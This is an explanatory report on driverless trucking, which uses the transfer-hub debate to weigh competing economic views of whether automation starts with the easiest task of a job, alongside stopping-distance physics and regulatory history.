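# Does AI Automation Start with the Easiest Part of a Job? Evidence from Driverless Trucks

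## How long-haul trucking works and what a transfer hub is

A driverless truck is a heavy freight truck that drives itself using cameras, radar, laser sensors and an onboard computer, with nobody in the cab to take over. American companies have been building these trucks since the mid-2010s, and at least one, Aurora, now hauls commercial freight with them. For much of that time, the leading developers planned to have computers drive the highway and people drive the streets at either end. The trailer would change trucks at a yard beside the highway, which Uber called a transfer hub. They chose this plan because of how freight moves now.

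### A load from shipper to receiver

Trucks carried nearly 71 percent of American freight, according to *Driverless?* (Viscelli, 2018). About two million people drive heavy trucks, and roughly one in five of them works for a long-distance truckload carrier, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). Long-distance, or long-haul, trips are longer than about 150 miles, and shorter trips are local.

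A full truckload is a shipment big enough to fill a trailer by volume or weight, so it goes straight from the shipper (such as a factory) to the receiver (such as a retailer's distribution center) without passing through a freight terminal. The driver arrives at the shipper in a tractor, the power unit that pulls the trailer. Sometimes a loaded trailer is waiting, and the driver only has to couple it by backing the tractor under it, locking it on, and connecting the air and electrical lines. Otherwise, the driver waits at a dock while the trailer is loaded. At the other end, the receiver empties the trailer, the driver swaps it for an empty one, or the driver leaves it there and departs with only the tractor. The driver then heads to the next load. No customer pays for this trip, which truckers call deadheading.

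Long-haul drivers do a good deal of work besides driving. They inspect the equipment, check that the weight sits legally over the axles, pick a route that avoids low bridges and truck bans, buy fuel, keep the freight secure, log hours, and deal with staff and paperwork at both ends. Alden Woodrow, who ran Uber's self-driving truck product, rode along with a load of tomatoes from Stockton to a cannery. In Route Fifty's *Could Self-Driving Trucks Be Good for Truckers?*, he recalled drivers climbing in and out of the cab to move axles and check brakes and air hoses. Viscelli estimated that driving may fill only about half of working time in many of the jobs most open to automation. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, gave this non-driving work as one of their main reasons for thinking that press accounts of millions of imminent job losses were overstated.

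Carriers pay nearly all long-distance truckload drivers by the piece, usually a fixed number of cents per mile. Some add a fee when a customer keeps a driver waiting, but often only after a set period, so drivers bear much of the cost of delays at the dock.

Other parts of the industry run differently. Less-than-truckload carriers combine small shipments from several customers. A local driver collects the freight and brings it to a terminal. A second driver does the linehaul, hauling a full trailer overnight or longer to another terminal, and a third delivers the freight. Parcel companies such as UPS and FedEx work the same way with small packages. Port drivers carry shipping containers over short distances between docks, rail yards and warehouses, and local delivery drivers make stops at stores and homes. Some big shippers, such as Walmart, run their own fleets.

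Less-than-truckload and parcel carriers already use different drivers for the local and highway legs of a trip. They have to stop at a terminal anyway to sort the freight. A full truckload doesn't need sorting, so a transfer hub would add two stops to a trip that now has none.

### The 11-hour limit

Those extra stops are worth considering because drivers have to sleep. Under the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a driver who has had 10 consecutive hours off duty may drive for at most 11 hours, and only within 14 hours of coming on duty. Time off during the day does not normally stop the 14-hour clock, so a driver who spends four hours at a shipper's dock has at most ten hours left in which to drive. Drivers must also take a half-hour break after eight hours of driving, and their time on duty is capped at 60 hours in seven days or 70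 in eight.

Most long-haul tractors carry one driver, so the freight stops when the driver sleeps. Viscelli allowed about nine hours for 450 miles of highway, or 50 miles an hour. At that speed, a 1,000-mile run takes 20 hours of driving. A lone driver needs about 31 hours to finish it, including a break in each of two shifts and a night's rest between them. A driverless truck would need 20 hours, plus any fuel stops. Viscelli thought highway automation would matter a great deal for freight moving between 500 and 1,000 miles, where limits on driving hours are most restrictive, and that it might double what a long-haul truck could do on the highway.

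### A trip through two hubs

Uber Freight's *How the hybrid network becomes a reality* describes the cycle that the company, Uber's freight-matching business, tested in the Southwest in 2022. A local driver picks up a preloaded trailer at the shipper's site and hauls it to a hub near the highway. This leg is called the "first mile", though it can be longer than a mile. At the hub, the driver unhooks the trailer and a self-driving tractor takes it over. Viscelli, who called these yards "autonomous truck ports", expected a driver or yard worker to supervise the coupling and perhaps check that the tractor was fueled and fit to drive.

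The self-driving tractor then takes the highway to a second hub near the receiver and drops the trailer. Another local driver hooks it to a third tractor and hauls it the "last mile" to the customer. If the timing works, no tractor leaves a hub without a load, because each local driver takes a trailer that has just come in and the self-driving tractor picks up whichever trailer is ready to go out.

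The trucking industry calls this model hub-to-hub. The alternative is door-to-door, in which the driverless truck goes from shipper to receiver, including on city streets. Hub-to-hub lets local drivers sleep at home. The local tractors can be electric, and the highway tractors can have gearing, tires and bodywork made for steady high speed. People keep the work that Uber Freight thought computers could not do, such as driving on city streets, getting through security gates, loading and handling documents.

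Engineers describe the limits of such a truck by its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which it was designed and approved. The formal definition in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, also covers geography, time of day and type of traffic. One truck's domain might be a few hundred miles of Texas interstate in dry weather. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when it has left its domain and then either hand control to a human or bring itself to a safe state. A truck with an empty cab must be able to reach a safe state on its own. On the 0-to-5 scale engineers use to grade automation, a truck that can do all this within its domain without human supervision is at Level 4, while a Level 5 truck could drive anywhere.

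A transfer hub is a yard at the edge of a driverless truck's operating domain. If that domain expands to include the streets leading to the warehouse, there is little reason for the truck to stop at the hub.

In this report, "driverless" means that no human drives or supervises from the cab. A truck with a safety driver aboard is supervised, however little that person does. Both kinds were on the road in 2026. In July, Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Aurora was expanding its driverless service with cheaper hardware. In September, its rival Kodiak was running trucks between Dallas and Houston with a safety observer aboard who did not have to take control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Kodiak hoped to remove the observer by the end of the year.

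### Beer, then hubs

In October 2016 a truck built by Otto, a startup that Uber had just bought, carried about 45,000 cans of Budweiser down Interstate 25 in Colorado, from Fort Collins to Colorado Springs. It covered more than 120 miles in about two hours, and Otto collected the market rate of $470. The state patrol monitored the run. Fortune's *Uber and Anheuser-Busch Make First Autonomous Trucking Beer Delivery* (2016) reported that, according to an Otto spokesman, the driver took the wheel only on the ramps. The rest of the way, the driver watched from the sleeper berth.

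The beer run separated highway driving from street driving but didn't use a transfer hub, since the same truck and driver made the whole trip. In its joint announcement with Otto, Anheuser-Busch (2016) looked forward to drivers resting or even sleeping on long stretches of highway, and asked whether the law would count that time as on duty. Otto's co-founder Lior Ron expected drivers to stay in the cab "for the foreseeable future".

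Uber dropped that idea within about a year. Its Advanced Technologies Group outlined transfer hubs in late 2017 and argued for them in a post on February 1, 2018. Transport Topics summarized the post in *How Autonomous Trucks Could Lead to More Driving Jobs, Not Fewer*. Uber argued that busy streets, docks and loading require skills that computers would struggle to match for years. It also predicted that cheaper freight would lead to more freight, and so to more local driving. Another startup, Embark, had a similar plan and was already passing trailers to human-driven trucks from the leasing company Ryder.

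By March 2018 Uber was testing trailer hand-offs on Interstate 40 in Arizona, using state transportation facilities as hubs. TechRadar described a hand-off at Topock, on the California border, in which two truckers parked side by side, unhooked, and left with each other's trailers. A licensed driver still sat at the controls of every self-driving truck. In *Uber looks to 'take the driver out of the vehicle'* (Dills, 2018), Woodrow said the company was "not building a truck that can back into a dock" and would probably concentrate on highways for a very long time. He also mentioned a truck from California that was overweight and reached the meeting point late. Uber closed its own truck program that summer, but Uber Freight kept arranging hub trips with other companies' trucks.

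### Viscelli's six scenarios

Viscelli's report came out that September. The labor center at the University of California, Berkeley, and a campaigning group, Working Partnerships USA, had commissioned it, and he had spent a year interviewing engineers, truck makers, drivers and unions. He sketched six ways in which trucking might adopt the technology:

1. Platooning with a driver in each truck. A wireless link makes the second truck brake and accelerate with the first, so they can run close together and save fuel. The second driver still steers. Viscelli thought this nearly ready and saw no job losses in it.
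2. Platooning behind one human. A driver leads a string of driverless trucks from one truck port to another and deals with breakdowns and bad weather.
3. Highway automation with remote driving. The truck drives itself on the interstate, and an operator at a workstation steers it through the streets. He rated this the least likely, since signals drop and somebody at the dock would have to take on the driver's other tasks.
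4. Autopilot, the beer-run model. The driver handles streets and customers and sleeps on the highway. Viscelli considered it highly undesirable. On a typical 500-mile load the highway leg lasts about nine hours, less than the ten hours of rest the law requires, and he feared drivers would work almost without pause.
5. Highway exit-to-exit. This is the hub-to-hub model.
6. Facility-to-facility. Where warehouses stand close to the interstate, the truck drives the whole way, and staff at each site do the coupling, fueling and inspection.

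He judged exit-to-exit the most likely scenario, absent a change in policy or economics, and estimated that it put about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs at risk. Most of the people he interviewed thought reliable local driving was decades away, but that trucks might manage a few stretches of highway within three years. He told Penn Today, in *Science fiction or the future of trucking?*, that cities were "just too complex for computers to navigate". A truck that could drive only on the highway might still be very profitable, because it would save wages and run around the clock, and he expected the equipment to add less than 20 percent to the price of a new tractor. Human drivers at each end would still do the non-driving work, so customers would not have to change much.

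That does not fully settle the question, because scenario 2, in which one human leads driverless trucks, also does well on most of the same points. Viscelli thought it was technically easier than exit-to-exit and better for drivers' jobs. He ranked exit-to-exit higher largely because Uber, Embark and others were aiming for it, and Silicon Valley showed little interest in platoons. His forecast depended on companies' intentions as much as on roads, and some of the companies have since turned away from hubs.

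In his sixth scenario, Viscelli noted that the few miles between an interstate exit and a big warehouse often run through industrial districts with few pedestrians, no parked cars and slow traffic. In some cases, he wrote, those roads suit a self-driving truck better than the interstate does. He still expected facility-to-facility trucking to come after exit-to-exit trucking, and only in limited places.

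### Niches

Highway driving is one of many tasks in a long-haul driver's job. It is also a niche, meaning a part of the job narrow and regular enough for a machine to take over while people keep the rest. The hub plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that automation starts in niches, with the easiest part of the work. The second is that it stays there long enough to justify building yards and to let long-haul drivers make a living as local ones. People make both assumptions about AI in offices and software teams too, often without noticing that they are separate. If the first is right and the second is wrong, a forecast that counts only the jobs in the niche will underestimate how many jobs automation affects.

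## Three views of how automation spreads from an easy start

People disagree about both of the hub plan's assumptions. Some expect machines to take over tasks in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest, so that hubs are a temporary stage before trucks that don't need them. Others think a machine that can do only the easy part is hardly worth buying, and that developers should try to automate the whole job. A third group expects automation to stall after the easy part, perhaps for decades, because the remaining work is harder to automate and the value of everything else depends on it.

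We call these three views easiest-first, whole-job and bottleneck. Few people hold any of them in pure form, and Lior Ron, who co-founded Otto, has helped run companies committed to two of them.

### The easiest part first

Economists who take this view break a job into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one more cheaply. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane started this line of work in 2003 with a paper on computers and skills. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down, and help people who solve problems or persuade others. They classed truck driving as a non-routine manual task, a category where they saw little scope for computers to replace people.

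Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built the idea into a general model in which the line between human and machine work can move. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call it the "workhorse framework" for studying automation. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, begins his list of the model's ingredients with the distinction between skills and tasks. A driver has skills, while backing a trailer up to a dock is a task that a firm can give to whichever person or machine does it most cheaply.

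Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write the rule like this:

ψₖ / r ≥ ψₗ / w

Here ψₖ is how much of a task one unit of machinery completes, and r is the cost of renting that unit. Similarly, ψₗ is how much of the task a worker completes, and w is the worker's wage. The firm automates the task when the inequality holds, meaning that the machine's cost per unit of work is no higher than the worker's.

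In a hypothetical trucking job with three tasks, a worker costs $30 an hour. On the highway, a machine takes one hour to do an hour of the worker's work. On city streets it takes three hours, because it drives slowly and often stops for help, and at the dock it takes 12. The table shows what the machine costs for each worker-hour it replaces, as its own hourly price falls.

| Machine's price per hour | Highway | Streets | Dock | Tasks the machine takes |
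|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | $180 | $720 | None |
| $24 | $24 | $72 | $288 | Highway |
| $9 | $9 | $27 | $108 | Highway and streets |
| $2 | $2 | $6 | $24 | All three |

The machine replaces the worker on the highway once its price falls to $30, on the streets at $10 and at the dock at $2.50. Nobody has to plan that order, because it follows from how good the machine is at each task relative to the person, which economists call comparative advantage. Higher wages can also lead to automation. At a machine price of $24, street driving would be automated if the worker's cost rose to $72.

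How long the highway stays a niche depends on how fast the machine's price falls from $30 to $10. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, task by task, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. If the machine's price fell at that pace while wages held steady, the highway niche would last about 37 years. If the machine improved by 30 percent a year, the niche would last a little over four years. So people who accept the task model could still disagree about whether transfer hubs are a sound investment.

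The same paper has evidence that automation keeps spreading to new tasks. A firm gains nothing at the moment it switches a task from workers to machines, because the two costs are equal. The gains come later, as the machines quickly improve. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 and had only kept improving the machines on the old ones, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity through 2023 would not have happened. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of workers and machines does not explain.) They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic", so the exact figure deserves some suspicion.

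They also allow for messier patterns than the one in the table. Machines may do several separate stretches of a job, with humans doing the work in between, so automation need not advance along a single frontier from easy to hard.

Acemoglu and Restrepo add a second force. As machines take over old tasks, new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, and these bring workers back. In a hub network, the new work might be coupling trailers to driverless tractors or helping stuck trucks remotely. The two forces may not balance. According to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that innovation focused too heavily on replacing people can hold down both wages and productivity growth.

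Clayton Christensen, a Harvard professor, presented the business version of the easiest-first view in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), which explains how cheap, limited products displace established ones. One of his cases is the steel minimill, a small plant that melts scrap. Early minimills made poor steel, so they sold reinforcing bar, which goes inside concrete. Its buyers accepted lower quality, and the big mills earned little on it and gave up that market. The minimills used the income and experience to make better steel, and moved up to angle iron, then structural beams, then sheet.

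Uber Freight made roughly this argument for trucks while Ron was running it. Uber Freight's *Our new report examines the future of autonomous trucking* called the hub-to-hub model a "practical starting point", with an immediate market of 25 billion miles of long-distance freight on the interstates. The company expected driverless trucks to spread corridor by corridor, starting in states with good weather and favorable rules. It thought hubs made most sense on long hauls, where the local legs are a smaller part of the cost. In The Trucker's *Autonomous tech helps make trucking safer, keep drivers healthier, developers say*, an executive at another developer said hubs would remove the "long-haul tedium" and leave people the shorter, more engaging routes.

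The minimill comparison is flawed, though, because a minimill's reinforcing bar is a finished product, while a shipper who buys only the highway leg still has to get the trailer from a yard to a warehouse some miles away.

### The whole job

Ron now thinks that hole is fatal. In August 2025 he became chief operating officer of Waabi, which develops self-driving software for trucks, and in FreightWaves' *Beyond the highway* he described "the highway trap". People still have to collect and deliver the load, which adds a few hundred dollars, and "the customer is not going to pay a single cent more." So either the carriers or the driverless truck company must absorb the cost, and it isn't clear why either would.

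He also worries about timing. Walmart and some other receivers fine carriers that arrive before or after a set window. A hub trip needs a punctual pickup, a punctual swap and a punctual delivery, and at least two other carriers would handle the first and last legs. If each of the three steps is on time 95 percent of the time and the delays are unrelated, the load arrives within its window only about 86 percent of the time.

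Ron expects hubs to make up between 5 and 15 percent of the future network. He was more critical in Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Developers Set Stage for Large-Scale Deployment*, where he called them, at best, "crutches for autonomy".

Other developers told Transport Topics much the same. Chris Urmson, who runs Aurora, said that going to customers' sites was "clearly the right answer". He also said that in freight you want to touch the truck as few times as possible, which is a reason not to swap trailers. Andrew Culhane of Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, wants freight to move much as it does today, "not some broken process created by way of autonomy". Robert Brown of Bot Auto, a startup that hauls freight with its own self-driving trucks, said that the local legs use up the profit margin and that some freight does run from hub to hub, "but not that much."

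Urmson went further and disputed that the highway is easy. He said the strange things that happen in cities also happen on freeways, less often but with far more energy involved. Aurora's trucks occasionally meet pedestrians running across several lanes of 60-mile-an-hour traffic, and at that speed a truck has to see much farther ahead. He said highway driving turned out to be "just differently hard". If he is right, the numbers in the table above are wrong, and a developer that can handle the highway may be closer to handling the streets than the hub plan assumed.

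Waabi's argument is partly about the size of the market. Waabi (2025) pointed out that tractor-trailers cover more than 40 percent of their miles on surface streets, which a highway-only truck cannot serve. That figure counts principal arterials, which include many wide, fast roads, so it overstates how much of the work looks like downtown driving. Waabi also makes a technical argument. Ron says its software learns to drive in a way that carries over from one kind of road to another, so the company is not solving the problem "road-by-road".

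All of these people sell door-to-door trucking or plan to, so we would expect them to find that customers want it. Ron's testimony is slightly stronger evidence because he sold the opposite a few years earlier. Aurora's practice is some evidence for the other side, since it was running trucks between its own terminals while Urmson explained why customers' sites were better. He said the aspiration had always been to go all the way.

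Demirer and colleagues have a theory about AI in general that fits these complaints. In their model, work is a sequence of steps. AI can do a step, but a person has to check the result, which takes time. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. Adding a step to the run makes failure somewhat more likely, but giving that step back to a person breaks the run and adds another check.

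To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a data scientist has to run an analysis and then draft a report. Checking anything the AI produces takes nine minutes, and when a check fails, the AI starts over. The AI gets the analysis right 80 percent of the time and the report right 90 percent of the time.

- If the AI does the analysis as a separate step, checking takes 9 ÷ 0.8 minutes on average, or about 11. By hand, the analysis takes eight, so on its own it should stay with the person.
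- If the person does the analysis and the AI drafts the report, the two steps take 8 + (9 ÷ 0.9), or 18 minutes.
- If the AI does both and the person checks only the report, they take 9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9), or 12.5 minutes.

The firm ends up giving the AI a step that a person does better. A transfer hub is a similar break in the work, except that a trailer is handed over instead of a draft. A driverless truck that is somewhat worse than a person on the last three miles might still be cheaper if using it lets the firm close two transfer yards.

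The comparison is imperfect because a bad draft wastes nine minutes, while a bad left turn can kill someone. Trucks would therefore need to be very reliable on the streets before anyone could extend the run that way, however much the yards cost.

Under this model, better AI may change little until it is reliable enough to link several steps, and then the firm reorganizes all at once. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result for a different reason. Doing one task keeps a worker sharp at related ones, so when the first few tasks in a cluster are automated, workers go on doing some of them for the practice. Automating those tasks therefore adds little, and automating the rest adds more.

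In AI, the purest form of the whole-job view is the "drop-in remote worker". In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pictured an AI agent that joins a company like a new hire. It would read the documents, use the same software as everyone else, message colleagues and work independently on a project for weeks. He argued that weaker AI systems need a lot of tedious integration work before they are useful. A drop-in worker would need far less, and it might arrive before most companies had finished integrating the weaker systems, in which case the economic effect would be sudden. Jones and Tonetti list him among the writers who think AI could set off explosive growth.

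Culhane's customers and Aschenbrenner's companies both want a machine that can take a person's place without new yards or workflows built around it. But that machine has to be good at nearly everything the person did, including the odd tasks nobody wrote down.

### Bottlenecks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone will clear that bar quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the economy about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They separate progress in methods, such as a new language model, from building usable products and from getting people and firms to adopt them, and they argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move.

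Driving is one of their main examples. Self-driving cars improved through a loop in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, used a similar loop to learn chess in a few hours by playing itself. For cars, the process took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the last. They expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is difficult, and smaller delays in ordinary offices, where much of an organization's knowledge is unwritten.

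Their account of electricity counts against the hope that a machine can be added to an existing process without changing the rest of it. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners who electrified did not gain much until they had rebuilt their factories around the production line. Ron and Aschenbrenner are both betting that customers this time can automate without a similar reorganization.

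Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time specifying what AI should do and monitoring it. They quote the sociologist Karen Levy, who studies truckers and expects machines to take over the rest of a driver's duties "much later" than highway driving. They concede that companies will always be tempted to let AI run a whole process, but doing so makes the process harder to follow and control, and they think the resulting risk will hold companies back. In a 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added that they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing quickly.

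Why should a few leftover tasks matter so much? The classic answer is in Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, failed in the cold. Kremer proposed that much ordinary production works this way, and wrote expected output as

E(y) = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

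There are n tasks, and each q is the share of the product's value that remains after a given worker performs one of them. A q of 0.95, for example, could mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product. The most important feature of the formula is that the q's are multiplied together. Capital is k, with exponent a, and B is output per worker when everything goes right.

Automating most of a job can make the remaining human task more important. Suppose a job has five tasks and a worker performs each at 0.9 quality. The product keeps 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of its value. If machines take over four of the tasks and do them perfectly, the product keeps 90 percent. If the worker then slips to 0.5 on the last task, the product loses 40 percentage points of its value. Before automation, the same slip would have reduced it by 26 points.

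Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to AI and add a limited working day. When a machine takes some tasks, the worker can spend the freed hours on the others and do them better. The economist Alex Imas explains the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* If a worker has h hours and n tasks, machines take k of the tasks at quality θ, and a is the worker's productivity, output is

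θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. With no machines, each task gets two hours and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If machines can do a task at quality 2, as well as the worker did, automating one task raises output to about 38, because the worker can spread the eight hours over the other three. Automating two or three tasks raises output to 64, and automating all four returns it to 16.

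So a machine that does every task as well as the old worker did still can't replace the worker without losing three-quarters of the output. To take over the last task without loss, it would have to match a person who spends all eight hours on that task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indexes that count how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another.

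This applies less clearly to truckers. A driver who no longer covers the highway can't use the free hours to deliver the same trailer much better. He can deliver more trailers, but that helps him only if there are more to deliver.

Imas thinks trucking is the exception. A consultant has seven or eight tasks, so a firm that automates two of them still needs the consultant. He describes a long-haul driver's job as mostly moving a truck from one point to another while other people handle the loading and logistics. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm has far more reason to spend the money when that task is the only one the driver still does, because the firm then saves the driver's whole wage.

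Levy contradicts Imas's description of the driver's job, and so does Viscelli's estimate of how much of the work isn't driving. But the number of tasks in a job isn't fixed. If dock staff take over the inspection and the paperwork, the job becomes more like the one Imas describes, and the bottleneck no longer protects the driver.

A commenter on the essay added that firms may wait to automate a job with many tasks until other people's inventions can do nearly all of them, and then automate the rest at once. A worker in such a job would become steadily more valuable "until suddenly, you're not." Under the O-ring model, the worker's experience would then fit the bottleneck view for a long time before abruptly switching to fit the whole-job view.

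The same logic applies to a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links, and assume that plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. How strongly this holds depends on σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another and which they set below one. If σ is one-half and three equally important tasks each have an output of 3, the formula gives a total of 1. Making two of the tasks infinitely productive raises the total only to 3.

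When they run their model forward with automation continuing at its historical pace, growth reaches just 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they instead assume that the whole economy improves the way the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth won't speed up much until the vast majority of the weak links are automated.

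People who expect faster change mostly accept the formula but dispute the dates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) contrasts the 13 percent growth by 2040 in the pair's fastest scenario with its own forecast of at least 30 percent, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. That seems right, and the formula can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't include the date when a machine learns to do the last task.

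The best recent statement of the bottleneck view for trucking is D'Agostino and Fuller's *Autonomous Trucking* (2026), from the University of California, Davis. They reviewed the research and held 18 interviews with experts from industry, labor and government (D'Agostino 2026, *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy Could Increase Job Quality, Road Safety*). They considered three paths: driverless trucks, platoons, and driver-assistance systems that leave a person in charge. They concluded that teams of people and machines "will remain integral" on all three, and that partial automation will probably spread faster than driverless trucks.

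This is expert judgment, and it covers more than drivers. The lasting human roles include designing, testing, supervising and maintaining the trucks, sometimes remotely. People could remain integral to trucking in these roles even if most of today's long-haul drivers lose their jobs.

### Where the views disagree

The three views differ on several points that evidence can settle, at least in part.

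1. How hard the highway is. On the easiest-first view, developers should manage driverless highways well before driverless streets. If Urmson is right that the two are differently hard, they should arrive close together. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow going on both.

2. What a hand-off costs. The whole-job case for trucks rests heavily on this. If yards and local legs turn out cheap next to the savings on the highway, Ron's trap isn't much of a trap, and companies can run hubs at a profit for as long as street driving stays difficult.

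3. How many driving jobs are at risk. A forecaster who expects the niche to last counts highway jobs and stops. One who expects it to widen has to add the local jobs later, and one who expects door-to-door trucks has to count both from the beginning.

4. Where displaced drivers go. The promise of local work close to home depends on hubs existing. It holds for decades if the bottlenecks hold, and for a few years if machines work steadily through the tasks. If developers skip hubs, most of those new local jobs never appear.

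5. Whether office work follows the same order. AI might take the easiest tasks wherever they occur, or it might take runs of neighboring steps and eventually whole roles. If the bottleneck view is right, people should keep their jobs and spend more of the day checking what AI does.

6. Whether experience in a niche carries over. Waabi says its software can generalize across roads without billions of miles of physical testing, and Torc says a simulator can take its software through a human lifetime of scenarios in about an hour. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* has an example of what testing can miss: Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another incessantly. If surprises like that are common, each new kind of road needs its own long trial, and the same may be true of each new kind of office.

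7. How fast risk builds up. If machines move outward one task at a time, regulators and insurers get to see small failures before large ones. A company that goes straight for the whole job exposes the public to many new situations at once. People who expect bottlenecks count on human supervisors to catch mistakes along the way, which works only as long as companies keep paying for the supervisors.

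## Was highway driving the easy part? The record from 2016 to 2026

An interstate highway has no traffic lights or crossings, and oncoming traffic runs on a separate roadway. The law keeps pedestrians and cyclists off almost all of it, and painted lines mark the lanes for hundreds of miles. A truck that holds its lane and keeps its distance is doing most of the driving. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) calls highway driving a task that should be straightforward to automate, "at least on the face of it", but notes that these trucks have seemed close to takeoff for a very long time.

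Driverless cars reached cities before driverless trucks reached the highway, which suggests that orderly roads were not what mattered most. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began offering the public taxi rides with nobody at the wheel in suburban Phoenix in October 2020. Aurora's driverless freight service began in April 2025.

Waymo started with highways. In 2012, when it was still a project inside Google, it lent employees cars that steered themselves on the freeway, provided they kept watching the road. Cabin cameras recorded people playing with their phones, and one asleep. Google dropped the highway product and began developing cars that would need no human attention, starting on slow streets. By 2012, then, a computer could handle a freeway with an alert person supervising. Removing that person took more than another decade, and for trucks the first reason is physics.

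### Stopping from 65 miles an hour

A loaded American tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold and a is how hard they slow the truck. Two seconds is a fair delay for a human driver, with about a second and a half to notice and react and half a second for the air brakes to build pressure. Hard braking on a dry road might reach 0.4 g, or four-tenths of the acceleration of gravity. On a wet road the figure might be half that, and a gentle stop, which protects the cargo and the car behind, uses about 0.1 g. The results below are in feet, rounded to the nearest five.

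| Truck's speed and braking | Before the brakes take hold | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, hard stop, dry | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 65 mph, hard stop, dry | 190 | 355 | 545 |
| 65 mph, hard stop, wet | 190 | 705 | 895 |
| 65 mph, gentle stop | 190 | 1,410 | 1,600 |

The second row is close to the 525 feet that American safety campaigns quote. A computer that reacts a second sooner than a person stops the truck about 95 feet shorter, but software can't change the fact that braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

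Detecting an object at 545 feet is not enough, because the truck also has to work out what it is. At long range a laser sensor gets only a few points back from a small object, which could be a plastic bag or a piece of tire. If the truck brakes hard for every bag, somebody will eventually run into the back of it, but if it waits to be sure, it may have no room left. So it needs enough range to look for several seconds and still slow down gently or change lanes.

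In slides for the California Transportation Commission, Aurora (2026) said its new long-range lidar, a laser sensor, reaches 1,000 meters and gives the truck more than 34 seconds to plan. A truck at 65 miles an hour covers 1,000 meters in just over 34 seconds. The gentle stop in the table takes about half that distance. The sensor also measures an object's speed, so the truck can detect sooner whether the object is parked or moving.

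A city car can make do with much less. It drives slowly, and when its software is confused it can usually just stop, though this may annoy other drivers. It also does less damage when it makes a mistake. The truck weighs 16 times as much as a 5,000-pound car, and at 65 miles an hour it has over 100 times the kinetic energy of the car at 25.

### A breakdown with nobody aboard

Stopping in a highway lane is dangerous because the traffic behind is moving at 65 mph. Sooner or later, a truck blows a tire or loses air pressure. A driver feels the problem, steers to the shoulder, and gets out to look. A driverless truck has to detect the fault with its own sensors and find a shoulder, which some bridges and construction zones don't have. The driver is also the backup if the power steering or electronics fail. Without one, the truck needs a second set of brake and steering controls, which truck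 makers previously had no reason to build.

Federal rules also require a driver who stops on a highway, including on the shoulder, to switch on the flashers and, within ten minutes, set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway they go roughly 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck, and a truck with no one aboard can't put them there.

In January 2023 Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to let driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. The companies argued that beacons come on at once, that drivers notice them, and that nobody has to walk along a live highway to set them up. The argument has some merit, because another truck at 65 miles an hour covers 200 feet in about two seconds, so triangles protect people only if drivers see them from much farther back. But when a truck stops just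 past a bend or the crest of a hill, the rules require the driver to carry a triangle back beyond it, and a beacon stays on the truck.

The agency refused the exemption in December 2024. It found too little evidence of equal safety and considered the request too broad, because the exemption would also have covered other companies' driverless trucks. Aurora sued. In October 2025 the agency gave it a three-month waiver to use the beacons.

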